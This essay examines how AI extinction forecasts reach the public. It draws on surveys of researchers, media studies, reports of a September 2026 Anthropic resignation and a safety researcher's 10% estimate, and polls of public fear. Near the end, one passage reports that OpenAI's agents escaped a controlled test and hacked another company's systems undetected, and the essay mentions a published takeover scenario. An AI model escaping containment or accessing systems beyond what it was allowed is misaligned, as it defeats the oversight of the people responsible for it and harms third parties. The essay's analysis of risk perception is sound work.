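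MacKenzie's idea is about how certain insiders are, so their fear doesn't refute it. A researcher whose estimate of disaster rises from 1% to 30% is more afraid but also less sure of what will happen. Some of the sources thought the problem could be fixed and others wanted to stop training new models, which fits MacKenzie's idea. But one researcher sounded certain, saying that if companies make models smarter than people, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", according to IBTimes UK's article on the Axios report.

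The report is a bigger problem for the UCL team, who used the idea to suggest that public debate sounds more extreme than researchers do because powerful people at some distance from the work dominate it. The alarm in the report came from inside the companies that build the models. Jacob Coxon made a similar claim when he resigned from Anthropic in September. Curi and colleagues quote him as saying that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, some powerful people make the field sound calmer than it is. But he had just resigned in protest, and others may remember the same conversations differently.

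Neither two dozen sources nor the July 2026 appeal can show what most employees think. People who are afraid have more reason to talk to a journalist, and safety staff look for dangerous behaviour as part of their job. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described an earlier series of warnings and resignations that February, and noted that several of the frightened people were responsible for policing the models' safety. In ESPAI's 2023 survey, which didn't rely on researchers approaching the press, industry and academic respondents gave the same median risk of extinction.

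Company staff may have become more worried since 2023 because they have seen things that other researchers haven't. Andrew Curran, an AI commentator, wrote that attitudes among people he knew at the companies began to change in June 2026. He attributed this to more persistent models and the abilities they showed in internal tests, though IBTimes UK points out that he was relying on personal experience. University researchers can't examine unreleased models, so two equally careful people could disagree simply because only one has seen the results. Companies could reduce this kind of disagreement by publishing their tests or letting outsiders repeat them.

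## Whose forecasts reach the public

Most people learn what AI researchers think from the news and social media, not from surveys. A small number of people make most of the public statements there.

*Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a Reuters Institute study by a team at the University of Oxford, counted how often major news outlets had mentioned each of the 150 most cited academic AI experts in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States up to September 2019. Ten people received 77% of the mentions in Britain and ten received 70% in the United States, though each group of ten had less than a tenth of the citations. More than half of the experts in each country had no mentions at all.

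The 16% of experts with an industry affiliation got 65% of the mentions, while an expert's citations had no clear relation to how often they were mentioned. Companies have large press offices, but they also hire academics who are already famous, so the attention may have led to some of these ties.

Journalists told the team that they return to the same people because of deadlines. One British technology reporter said that "once you find somebody who has got a plausible manner and speaks well", you tend to stick with them. Some reporters also reused quotations from other outlets, so a researcher who had been quoted once was likely to be quoted again.

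### From Kurzweil to Hinton

Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched British newspapers for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". She found about 200. The earliest, from 2007, covered a television series whose guests included Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil, a computer scientist whose forecasts for AI are unusually early. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. Bostrom continued to appear in the articles Nerlich found, but Kurzweil did not.

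In 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two physicists wrote in *The Independent* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake. The same year, Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and Elon Musk tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. From 2015 Musk's name appeared more often, alongside those of Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 and warned of the danger. Unlike most of the others, he was a leading AI researcher.

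Two publications in 2025 drew attention to more extreme forecasts. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, though the title doesn't predict that anyone will build it. "AI 2027", from the AI Futures Project founded by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is a scenario in which superintelligent systems push people aside and eventually exterminate them, with an alternative ending in which people keep control. A scenario describes a possible course of events, but the year in the title makes this one easy to mistake for a firm prediction.

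### Famous estimates and the surveyed middle

Insiders call a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe their "p(doom)". The estimates below come from *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) and *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026). The last column compares them with the field, using the quartiles of a December 2024 survey, almost certainly ESPAI's. The newsletter writer Richard Hanania gives those quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, so a quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and a quarter were at or above 25%.

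| Person | Public estimate | Place among the surveyed researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Probably the lowest quarter |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 10–20% | Second-highest quarter |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Second-highest quarter |
| Elon Musk, entrepreneur | 10–30% | Around the border of the highest quarter |
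| Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety | Over 80% | Highest quarter |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the 2025 book | Over 95% | Highest quarter |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.99% | Highest quarter |

These people don't all mean the same thing by "doom". Amodei's 25%, for example, was the chance that things go "really, really badly". Still, Hinton and Amodei are more worried than the typical respondent but less worried than about a quarter of respondents, so some famous worriers are not extreme by the field's standards.

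Yampolskiy is an outlier, though it is hard to say how far out. Field put his estimate of the chance of catastrophe at 99%, which leaves a 1 in 100 chance of avoiding it, whereas 99.99% would leave only 1 in 10,000.

Forecasts of early arrival stand out more clearly. ESPAI's 2023 forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is 2029, 18 years earlier, and the year in the title "AI 2027" is 20 years earlier. However, the survey's date can change a lot between rounds, so the gap may have shrunk.

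### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon was 27, had studied mathematics at Cambridge, and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces much of what he wrote. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believed that it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He was optimistic that companies could coordinate, but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

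Minutes later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He also wrote that the risk from present models was low, and that he worried about future systems that improve themselves.

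Coxon's post had drawn more than 110 million views when Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. X can count the same person more than once, so fewer people than that saw it. According to Perfil's *Quién es Evan Hubinger*, Hubinger was practically unknown outside AI before media around the world repeated his estimate.

International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes Coxon as telling CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now" because current models aren't intelligent enough. But he told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and he told *WIRED* of a "consensus" that the next year or two would be "crunch time for humanity". He was quoting colleagues at Anthropic, so this was a consensus within one company at most.

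Some news reports attributed the 10% figure carefully. The BBC, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), described it as the belief of one top safety researcher at Anthropic. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* said the figure was Hubinger's personal view and not an official Anthropic estimate.

Other reports made the warning sound more like a view held across the profession. Scribner's Axios article began with "AI researchers" who "shook the world" by acknowledging that AI might kill off humanity within a decade. Axios' later article described "leading AI researchers" as routinely calculating the risk of extinction. A *Wall Street Journal* explainer, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, appeared under a line about "a growing chorus of AI researchers".

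The summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* attributed the 10% estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changed "within the next decade" to "this decade". The article named Hubinger and gave the right period. Shendruk, who was criticising the estimate, also wrote that it referred to 2030. The writers may have combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's phrase "by the end of the decade". The shorter period makes the claim much stronger. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, while 10% over four years is about 2.6% a year.

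Coxon had written about "the people building AI" and Hubinger had written "we", so journalists didn't invent the generalisation. Most surveyed researchers do see some chance of extinction or a similar disaster, but the surveys don't support attributing Hubinger's number and date to the whole field. His 10% would have matched the median in ESPAI's latest round if he hadn't attached a date. The date made his forecast far more pessimistic than that of the experts on FRI's panel, whose median estimate was only a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity, even by 2050.

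### Objections printed at the time

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objected that people outside the industry hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title and assume it is an expert estimate. No established field has a record of predicting extinction by AI, so Gold thought that quoting a number implies expertise that nobody has. He also cited the software engineer Bryan Cantrill, who thought it irresponsible for technologists to spread such fear. Shendruk called the estimate "a hunch with a percent sign," and Khlaaf similarly complained that nobody can test such claims.

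Hinton partly agrees with these critics. In August 2026, according to Scribner, he told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities, himself included, is "just making a wild guess", but he still gave 10–20%. Giving a number can be an honest way to say that a danger is neither negligible nor certain, as long as readers know the number is a guess.

Others questioned the companies' motives. The *Wall Street Journal* explainer mentioned the investor David Sacks, an informal adviser to President Trump, who has accused Anthropic of using talk of risk to get rules that would hobble smaller competitors. Some people thought warnings of this kind were marketing. Axios noted that Hubinger's post came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and that others saw the post as a terrible blunder. His admission that the company has no plan for controlling superintelligence would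 be unusual marketing, although it suggests that the product is powerful.

In response to the warning, the optimists in the *Los Angeles Times* article said they expected people to notice problems and fix them, as programmers did before the year 2000 when they repaired software that could not handle the new date. They also thought even a very capable AI would need people to build and operate things in the physical world, which would give governments a chance to intervene.

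Shendruk also repeated the familiar complaint that talk of extinction is a distraction. She pointed to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reported cases of harm or near harm, such as a self-driving car that struck a child. If she is right, we might expect extinction to take up a large share of AI news.

### How often extinction appears in the news

After ChatGPT came out, doomsday scenarios "flooded" the media, according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. The June 2023 cover of *Time*, for example, read "THE END OF HUMANITY".

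The largest count gives a different impression. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from news outlets in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to summarise the harms in each article and sort them into categories. It found harms in 16,312 articles, and an article could count in several categories:

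| Kind of harm | Share of articles that reported harm |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy violations and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as overreliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as sexual images made without consent | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

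The existential category contains about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of all the AI articles the team collected. In a test against human coders, the model found at least 70% of the examples in each category shown here. Even if it missed 30% of the existential articles, and every article it put in that category belonged there, their share of the articles that reported harm would rise only to about 10%.

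Extinction came up even less often in major American newspapers before ChatGPT. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) examined 208 articles about AI published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and more than half discussed AI's shortcomings.

The claim that extinction dominated AI news is therefore wrong for these periods as a whole. Coverage of extinction could still have surged in the late spring of 2023, because an average over almost three years hides short bursts. Counting articles also gives a magazine cover the same weight as a brief report on an inside page. Paywalls and missing pages kept Allaham and colleagues from reading about three quarters of the articles they had identified. Their count stops almost two years before Coxon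 resigned, so it can't show extinction's share of the news in September 2026.

The amount of coverage also varies with the outlet's political bias. Existential risks appeared in 9.1% of the articles about harm from right-biased outlets and 6.8% of those from left-biased ones. In a related study of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same team compared how American outlets wrote about AI safety and failures. Right-biased outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-biased ones wrote more about unreliable systems.

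Companies appear in AI news much more often than extinction does. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, 155 articles cited someone from a business and only eight cited an activist. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found that 67% of the people quoted in the *New York Times*'s AI coverage in early 2024 worked in commercial technology, though it doesn't give the number of articles. An older British study, described in the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, found that nearly 60% of articles were about companies' new products, announcements and initiatives.

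Extinction risk may be a small part of AI news, but the company researchers who warn of it come from the group that journalists already quote most.

### Seven quotations from a hundred researchers

None of these studies recorded the probabilities that quoted people gave, so they can't show how far those people's views differ from the field's. The difference could be large. Suppose 100 researchers estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, with a median of 5%. Reporters want striking opinions, so they quote the people with the five highest estimates (50%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 99%) and two who answer 0%. The median among the people quoted would be 70%.

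| Estimate | All 100 researchers | The seven in the news |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 2 |
| 1% | 20 | 0 |
| 3% | 15 | 0 |
| 5% | 20 | 0 |
| 10% | 18 | 0 |
| 20% | 7 | 0 |
| 30% | 5 | 0 |
| 50% or more | 5 | 5 |
| Median | 5% | 70% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 55.6% |

Every quotation is accurate, and the reporters included both sides, but they quoted nobody in the range that includes 85 of the 100 researchers. The audience will probably conclude that the field is split between people who expect a catastrophe and people who consider it impossible, and that the first group is larger. If the reporters had picked seven researchers at random, there would have been about a 69% chance that none gave an estimate of 50% or more.

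Real reporters are less selective than this. Hinton and Amodei get a lot of attention, and many researchers share their estimates. But a researcher who thinks the risk is about 3% and doesn't feel strongly about it has little reason to write a dramatic post, and journalists have little reason to call. Repetition makes the problem worse, because ten articles that quote Yampolskiy can feel like evidence from ten experts.

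### Why an unusual forecaster may be worth hearing

An unusual forecast can still be right. Predicting in 2023 that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem within about three years would have seemed extreme, but it would have been correct. Kurzweil's 2029 forecast also looks much less eccentric now than it did in 2005.

Well-known sceptics can be wrong for years too. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of finding further progress implausible at each stage since GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Pinker also argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep growing, and that any system can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Faster progress than he expected makes him less credible as a forecaster, but it doesn't settle whether those claims are right.

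Some prominent forecasters are also leading scientists, like Hinton, or have seen unreleased models. According to Financial Express, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote two days before Coxon resigned that internal results had made him more confident that the current pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. His statement is useful evidence about the speed of progress, which a survey of university researchers could easily miss, but it is weaker evidence that such systems would kill people. People with inside knowledge can also be wrong, as Hinton was in his prediction about radiologists.

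A warning like Hubinger's is also worth reporting even if most researchers disagree with it. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe and that the company doesn't know how to make it safe. Nobody would want newspapers to wait for a survey of aircraft engineers before reporting that. The comparison is imperfect, because engineers can learn from long records of crashes and there are no such records for superintelligence. But Hubinger's job gives him direct knowledge of whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence, and his statement that it doesn't is alarming whether or not the 10% is a good estimate.

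## What the public believes and what shapes it

People who saw Hubinger's warning could conclude that AI is dangerous, that AI researchers think it is dangerous, or both. Someone who assumes that most researchers are calm may still fear AI because they distrust the companies that sell it, and someone who assumes that researchers are terrified may dismiss that fear as marketing. Most polls measure only how dangerous people think AI is and rarely show what caused that belief.

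### How dangerous people think AI is

One widely quoted figure comes from Yahoo/YouGov (2025), a survey of 1,770 American adults between 23 and 27 October 2025. Respondents judged how likely several predictions were to come true "at some point in the future". For "AI will destroy humanity", 53% chose either "very likely" (20%) or "somewhat likely" (34%), with the one-point difference due to rounding. "Not sure" was not an option, although it was for many other questions in the survey.

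Their other answers suggest that many of them had no settled opinion. In the same list, 61% thought AI would probably never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it would probably become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. At least 24% must have called both likely, though it is hard to see how both could come true. Only 47% expected AI's effect on humanity to be mostly negative, so some who thought AI would probably destroy humanity did not expect its effect to be mostly negative.

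Other pollsters have got very different results. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a much lower figure from a poll for the magazine *The Argument*, while Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the highest figure. MarketingProfs summarises a YouGov poll from late 2024, and The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports the results of a Public First poll for Politico.

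| Poll | Date and respondents | Opinion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Argument* | 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| YouGov | 27 November–3 December 2024, 1,110 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI may end the human race | 36% |
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025, 1,770 adults | AI is very or somewhat likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
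| Politico | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026, adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Wording probably explains much of this range. A person who puts the risk at 5% can say both that they are concerned AI could threaten human survival and that extinction is unlikely. Timing may also explain some of it, since the two highest figures come from just after the warnings of September 2026. Politico's result also held outside the United States. In the six countries that Public First polled, between 55% and 65% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, according to a Ukrainian report, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

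Whether the 53% shows that the public is far more frightened than researchers, whose median in ESPAI was 5% or 10%, depends on what people mean by "somewhat likely". If they mean a chance above 50%, it does, because only about a quarter of researchers in the latest round gave even 25%. But they may use the phrase for anything they can easily imagine. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median member of the public gave a 35% chance of a far smaller AI disaster by 2050, well below the experts' figure. People who expected AI to destroy humanity within a few decades should have given a higher one.

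Few people treat the danger as urgent. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, while 25% thought AI was likely to cause extinction but did not name it as a top issue. About 2% both named AI and thought it was likely to cause extinction, so roughly two thirds of the voters who named AI did not think extinction was likely.

Like the UCL researchers, the public worries more about what people will do with AI than about AI acting alone. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, found that most Americans also worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Most wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

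In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of respondents said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The question is a poor measure of fear of extinction, because people may want AI to slow down out of concern for their jobs, their children's schooling or their electricity bills.

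### What people think AI researchers believe

None of these questions is about what people think AI researchers believe. A pollster could easily ask, for example, "What chance of human extinction do you think a typical AI researcher would give?" and compare the answers with those researchers gave in ESPAI.

The nearest result comes from the Politico poll, in which about half of respondents said that the AI leaders issuing warnings genuinely believed them, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). That result measures whether people think a few executives are sincere. A respondent could say yes without knowing whether most researchers agree with those executives.

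These polls therefore don't test the central claim that the public misunderstands what researchers think. People who complain that loud voices drown out the field assume this claim is true. They may be right, but the public could also underestimate how concerned researchers are. Someone who remembers only the sceptics may be surprised that the typical surveyed researcher sees a 5% chance of disaster.

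Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared the two groups' own opinions. Between August and October 2024, Pew surveyed 1,013 people living in the United States who had written papers for, or spoken at, AI-related conferences in 2023 and 2024. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, so "expert" is a broader category here than in ESPAI. Pew also asked 5,410 American adults many of the same questions in August 2024.

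| Opinion | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Government will not go far enough in regulating AI | 56% | 58% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |

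Pew's experts were much more optimistic about AI's effects than the public was, but they wanted about as much regulation and personal control. The UCL researchers were also more optimistic than the British public. Pew's expert results describe only the people who answered, and researchers who have built careers on AI have reasons to like it.

The large gaps concern jobs and everyday life, which people who predict extinction don't usually talk about, so they are less likely to have caused the public's gloom. But Pew's comparison doesn't show whether Americans know that experts are more optimistic than they are.

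### Opinion before and after the warnings

To see whether the warnings of September 2026 changed opinion, we need questions that pollsters asked in the same words before and after. Quinnipiac has repeated a question about the harm and good AI does in daily life. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on another, about AI's effect on society, that Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos have repeated.

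| Opinion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| AI is having a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, to 20 September 2026 |

The Quinnipiac figure hardly moved. The Reuters figure was the highest since the series began in March, but only 1,277 people took part in September. If the August sample was about the same size, chance alone could easily produce a difference of almost four points. On the same assumption, a true increase of more than about seven points is unlikely.

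Public opinion of AI had worsened well before Coxon resigned. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 percentage points in the year to March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI became less favourable that year after improving for two years, and that the shift was largest among young adults.

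Neither repeated question mentions extinction, though, so fear of extinction may have risen without affecting the answers. The title of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which covers a poll from 18–21 September, suggests that some kinds of concern did rise. SmarterArticles also says the September news changed public opinion, and cites 53% from Yahoo/YouGov followed by 63% from Politico. These figures aren't comparable, because many people would call a danger a "moderate risk" without calling it "likely".

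The largest change in the Pew Research Center (2026) series came between December 2022 and early August 2023, when the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% to 52%. It has stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey since, most recently in June 2026.

The jump in 2023 may have happened because famous people's warnings frightened the public or because of ChatGPT, and we can't tell which from the timing. Hinton left Google and hundreds of experts signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in those months. Millions of people also tried ChatGPT for the first time then, and employers, teachers and journalists began to discuss what it would change.

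Concern about extinction itself did not keep rising after that. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. By late 2024 the share was 36%. The ten-point drop is too large to be sampling error alone, though the questions asked before this one may have differed between the surveys. If the warnings of 2023 caused some of the original concern, much of their effect may have worn off within two years.

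### Experiments with warnings

Experiments show cause and effect better than trends do, because the researcher decides who sees what. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see news headlines about an AI catastrophe, AI's immediate harms or AI's benefits, then asked how concerned they were about different risks.

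The catastrophe headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms such as bias, which worried them much more than extinction did. This is good evidence against the complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from immediate harms. It doesn't rule out the complaint in *Nature*'s editorial, which is partly about governments.

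A study of a live event found a similar increase, but its design was much weaker. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about why superintelligence could kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Their mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median makes the change look larger, because it moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher range and six chose a lower one.

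People who were new to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only "a little" about such arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised theirs and two lowered them. The groups are tiny, but the pattern resembles the result of Field's experiment, in which reading a warning hardly changed the opinions of people who worked in machine learning.

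There are several reasons to be cautious about the Harvard result:

- The audience had chosen to attend and was already very worried.
- There was no comparison group that heard a different talk.
- Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were unconvinced.
- After an hour on the subject, people may have felt they were expected to report more concern, even anonymously.
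- Soares, who gave the talk, also co-wrote the paper.

Both studies measured opinions soon after the message, so they can't show how long the effect lasts. Neither study told people what AI researchers as a group think. To test the claim about misperception, a team could show some people Hubinger's statement alone and others the same statement with ESPAI's full spread of answers. The team would then ask everyone for their own estimate and their guess at the typical researcher's estimate.

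It is hard to predict how the public would react to researchers' estimates of the risk. Seeing the spread should calm people who had assumed that most researchers expect a catastrophe, but those who had thought the subject was science fiction might become more worried on learning that half of the researchers put the risk at 10% or more.

### Jobs, politics and other causes

By most measures, fear of job losses is more widespread than fear of extinction, and it has grown. In August 2024, Pew Research Center found that 64% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In June 2026, 71% did. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was the loss of jobs like his, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running day and night. About eight in ten respondents in that poll said it was extremely or very important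 for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers.

Most people who expect AI to cause job losses seem to think those losses will fall on others, or at least did until recently. In the late 2024 YouGov poll, 72% were not concerned about losing their own job or having their hours cut because of AI. General pessimism could still affect answers about extinction, since people who think AI is bad for the country may readily agree with other bad predictions about it. CBS News found that fears about jobs and pessimism about AI went together, but this link doesn't show which caused the other.

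Politics has had a clear effect on public opinion that doesn't show up in national averages. The next table, from Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026), gives the share of each group that was more concerned than excited about AI.

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | 37% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | 52% |
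| 2025 | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | 52% |

Since 2023, concern has fallen by ten points among Republicans and risen by ten among Democrats, so the average has stayed the same. Views on extinction have also split. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

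People probably interpret warnings according to which politicians and companies they trust. Liberals and conservatives could hear the same famous forecasters during those years, so their fears should have moved together if forecasts alone determined them. SmarterArticles recounts that President Trump dismissed fears of extinction as a hoax in September 2026, but his remarks can't have started the split, because Pew had already found the parties switching positions in June.

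Using AI doesn't seem to remove people's worries. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 48% of daily users are worried about it. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 85% of people who had tried chatbots found them helpful. Knowledge doesn't reliably calm people either. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI feared that it would end humanity, compared with 36% of all adults, though people are poor judges of their own knowledge.

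Films may explain why the danger is easy to imagine. Theusch mentioned *Terminator*, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody", and thought people related to it. But the first *Terminator* came out in 1984, so it alone can't explain why concern jumped in 2023 or why liberals became more worried than conservatives.

Real incidents have also given people reasons for concern. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems without either company knowing at first. That news could convince readers that AI can get out of control, even if they had never seen an expert forecast. Reuters/Ipsos conducted its poll after both the hacking news and the resignation and did not ask respondents which had influenced them, so the results can't show how much each contributed to the three-point rise.

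### How much to attribute to extreme forecasters

The experiments suggest that extinction warnings raise concern about extinction, at least briefly and among people new to the subject. The warnings of September 2026 also reached a large audience. According to The Straits Times, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight.

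But much of that news did not come from extreme forecasters. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all supported a more careful pace that month, and Amodei's published risk estimate is within the range that many surveyed researchers give. If their statements frightened people, it was because company leaders are prominent, and journalists could not have prevented that by quoting only people with typical opinions.

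Quinnipiac University found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Some of these people may ignore those leaders' warnings about AI. Others may find the warnings more frightening because they don't trust the leaders to prevent a disaster.

There is much less reason to attribute the public's general dislike of AI to extreme forecasters. Their predictions can't easily explain why people expect fewer jobs, or why AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025) found that 41% were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact. Quinnipiac's measure of everyday harm also rose before the most widely read warning came out.

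Forecasters may have had more influence on what pollsters ask. Quinnipiac's September announcement begins with the recent warnings about rogue AI agents, and its headline result is about human survival. When pollsters ask about extinction more often, newspapers print more headlines about how many people fear it, even if public fear hasn't grown.
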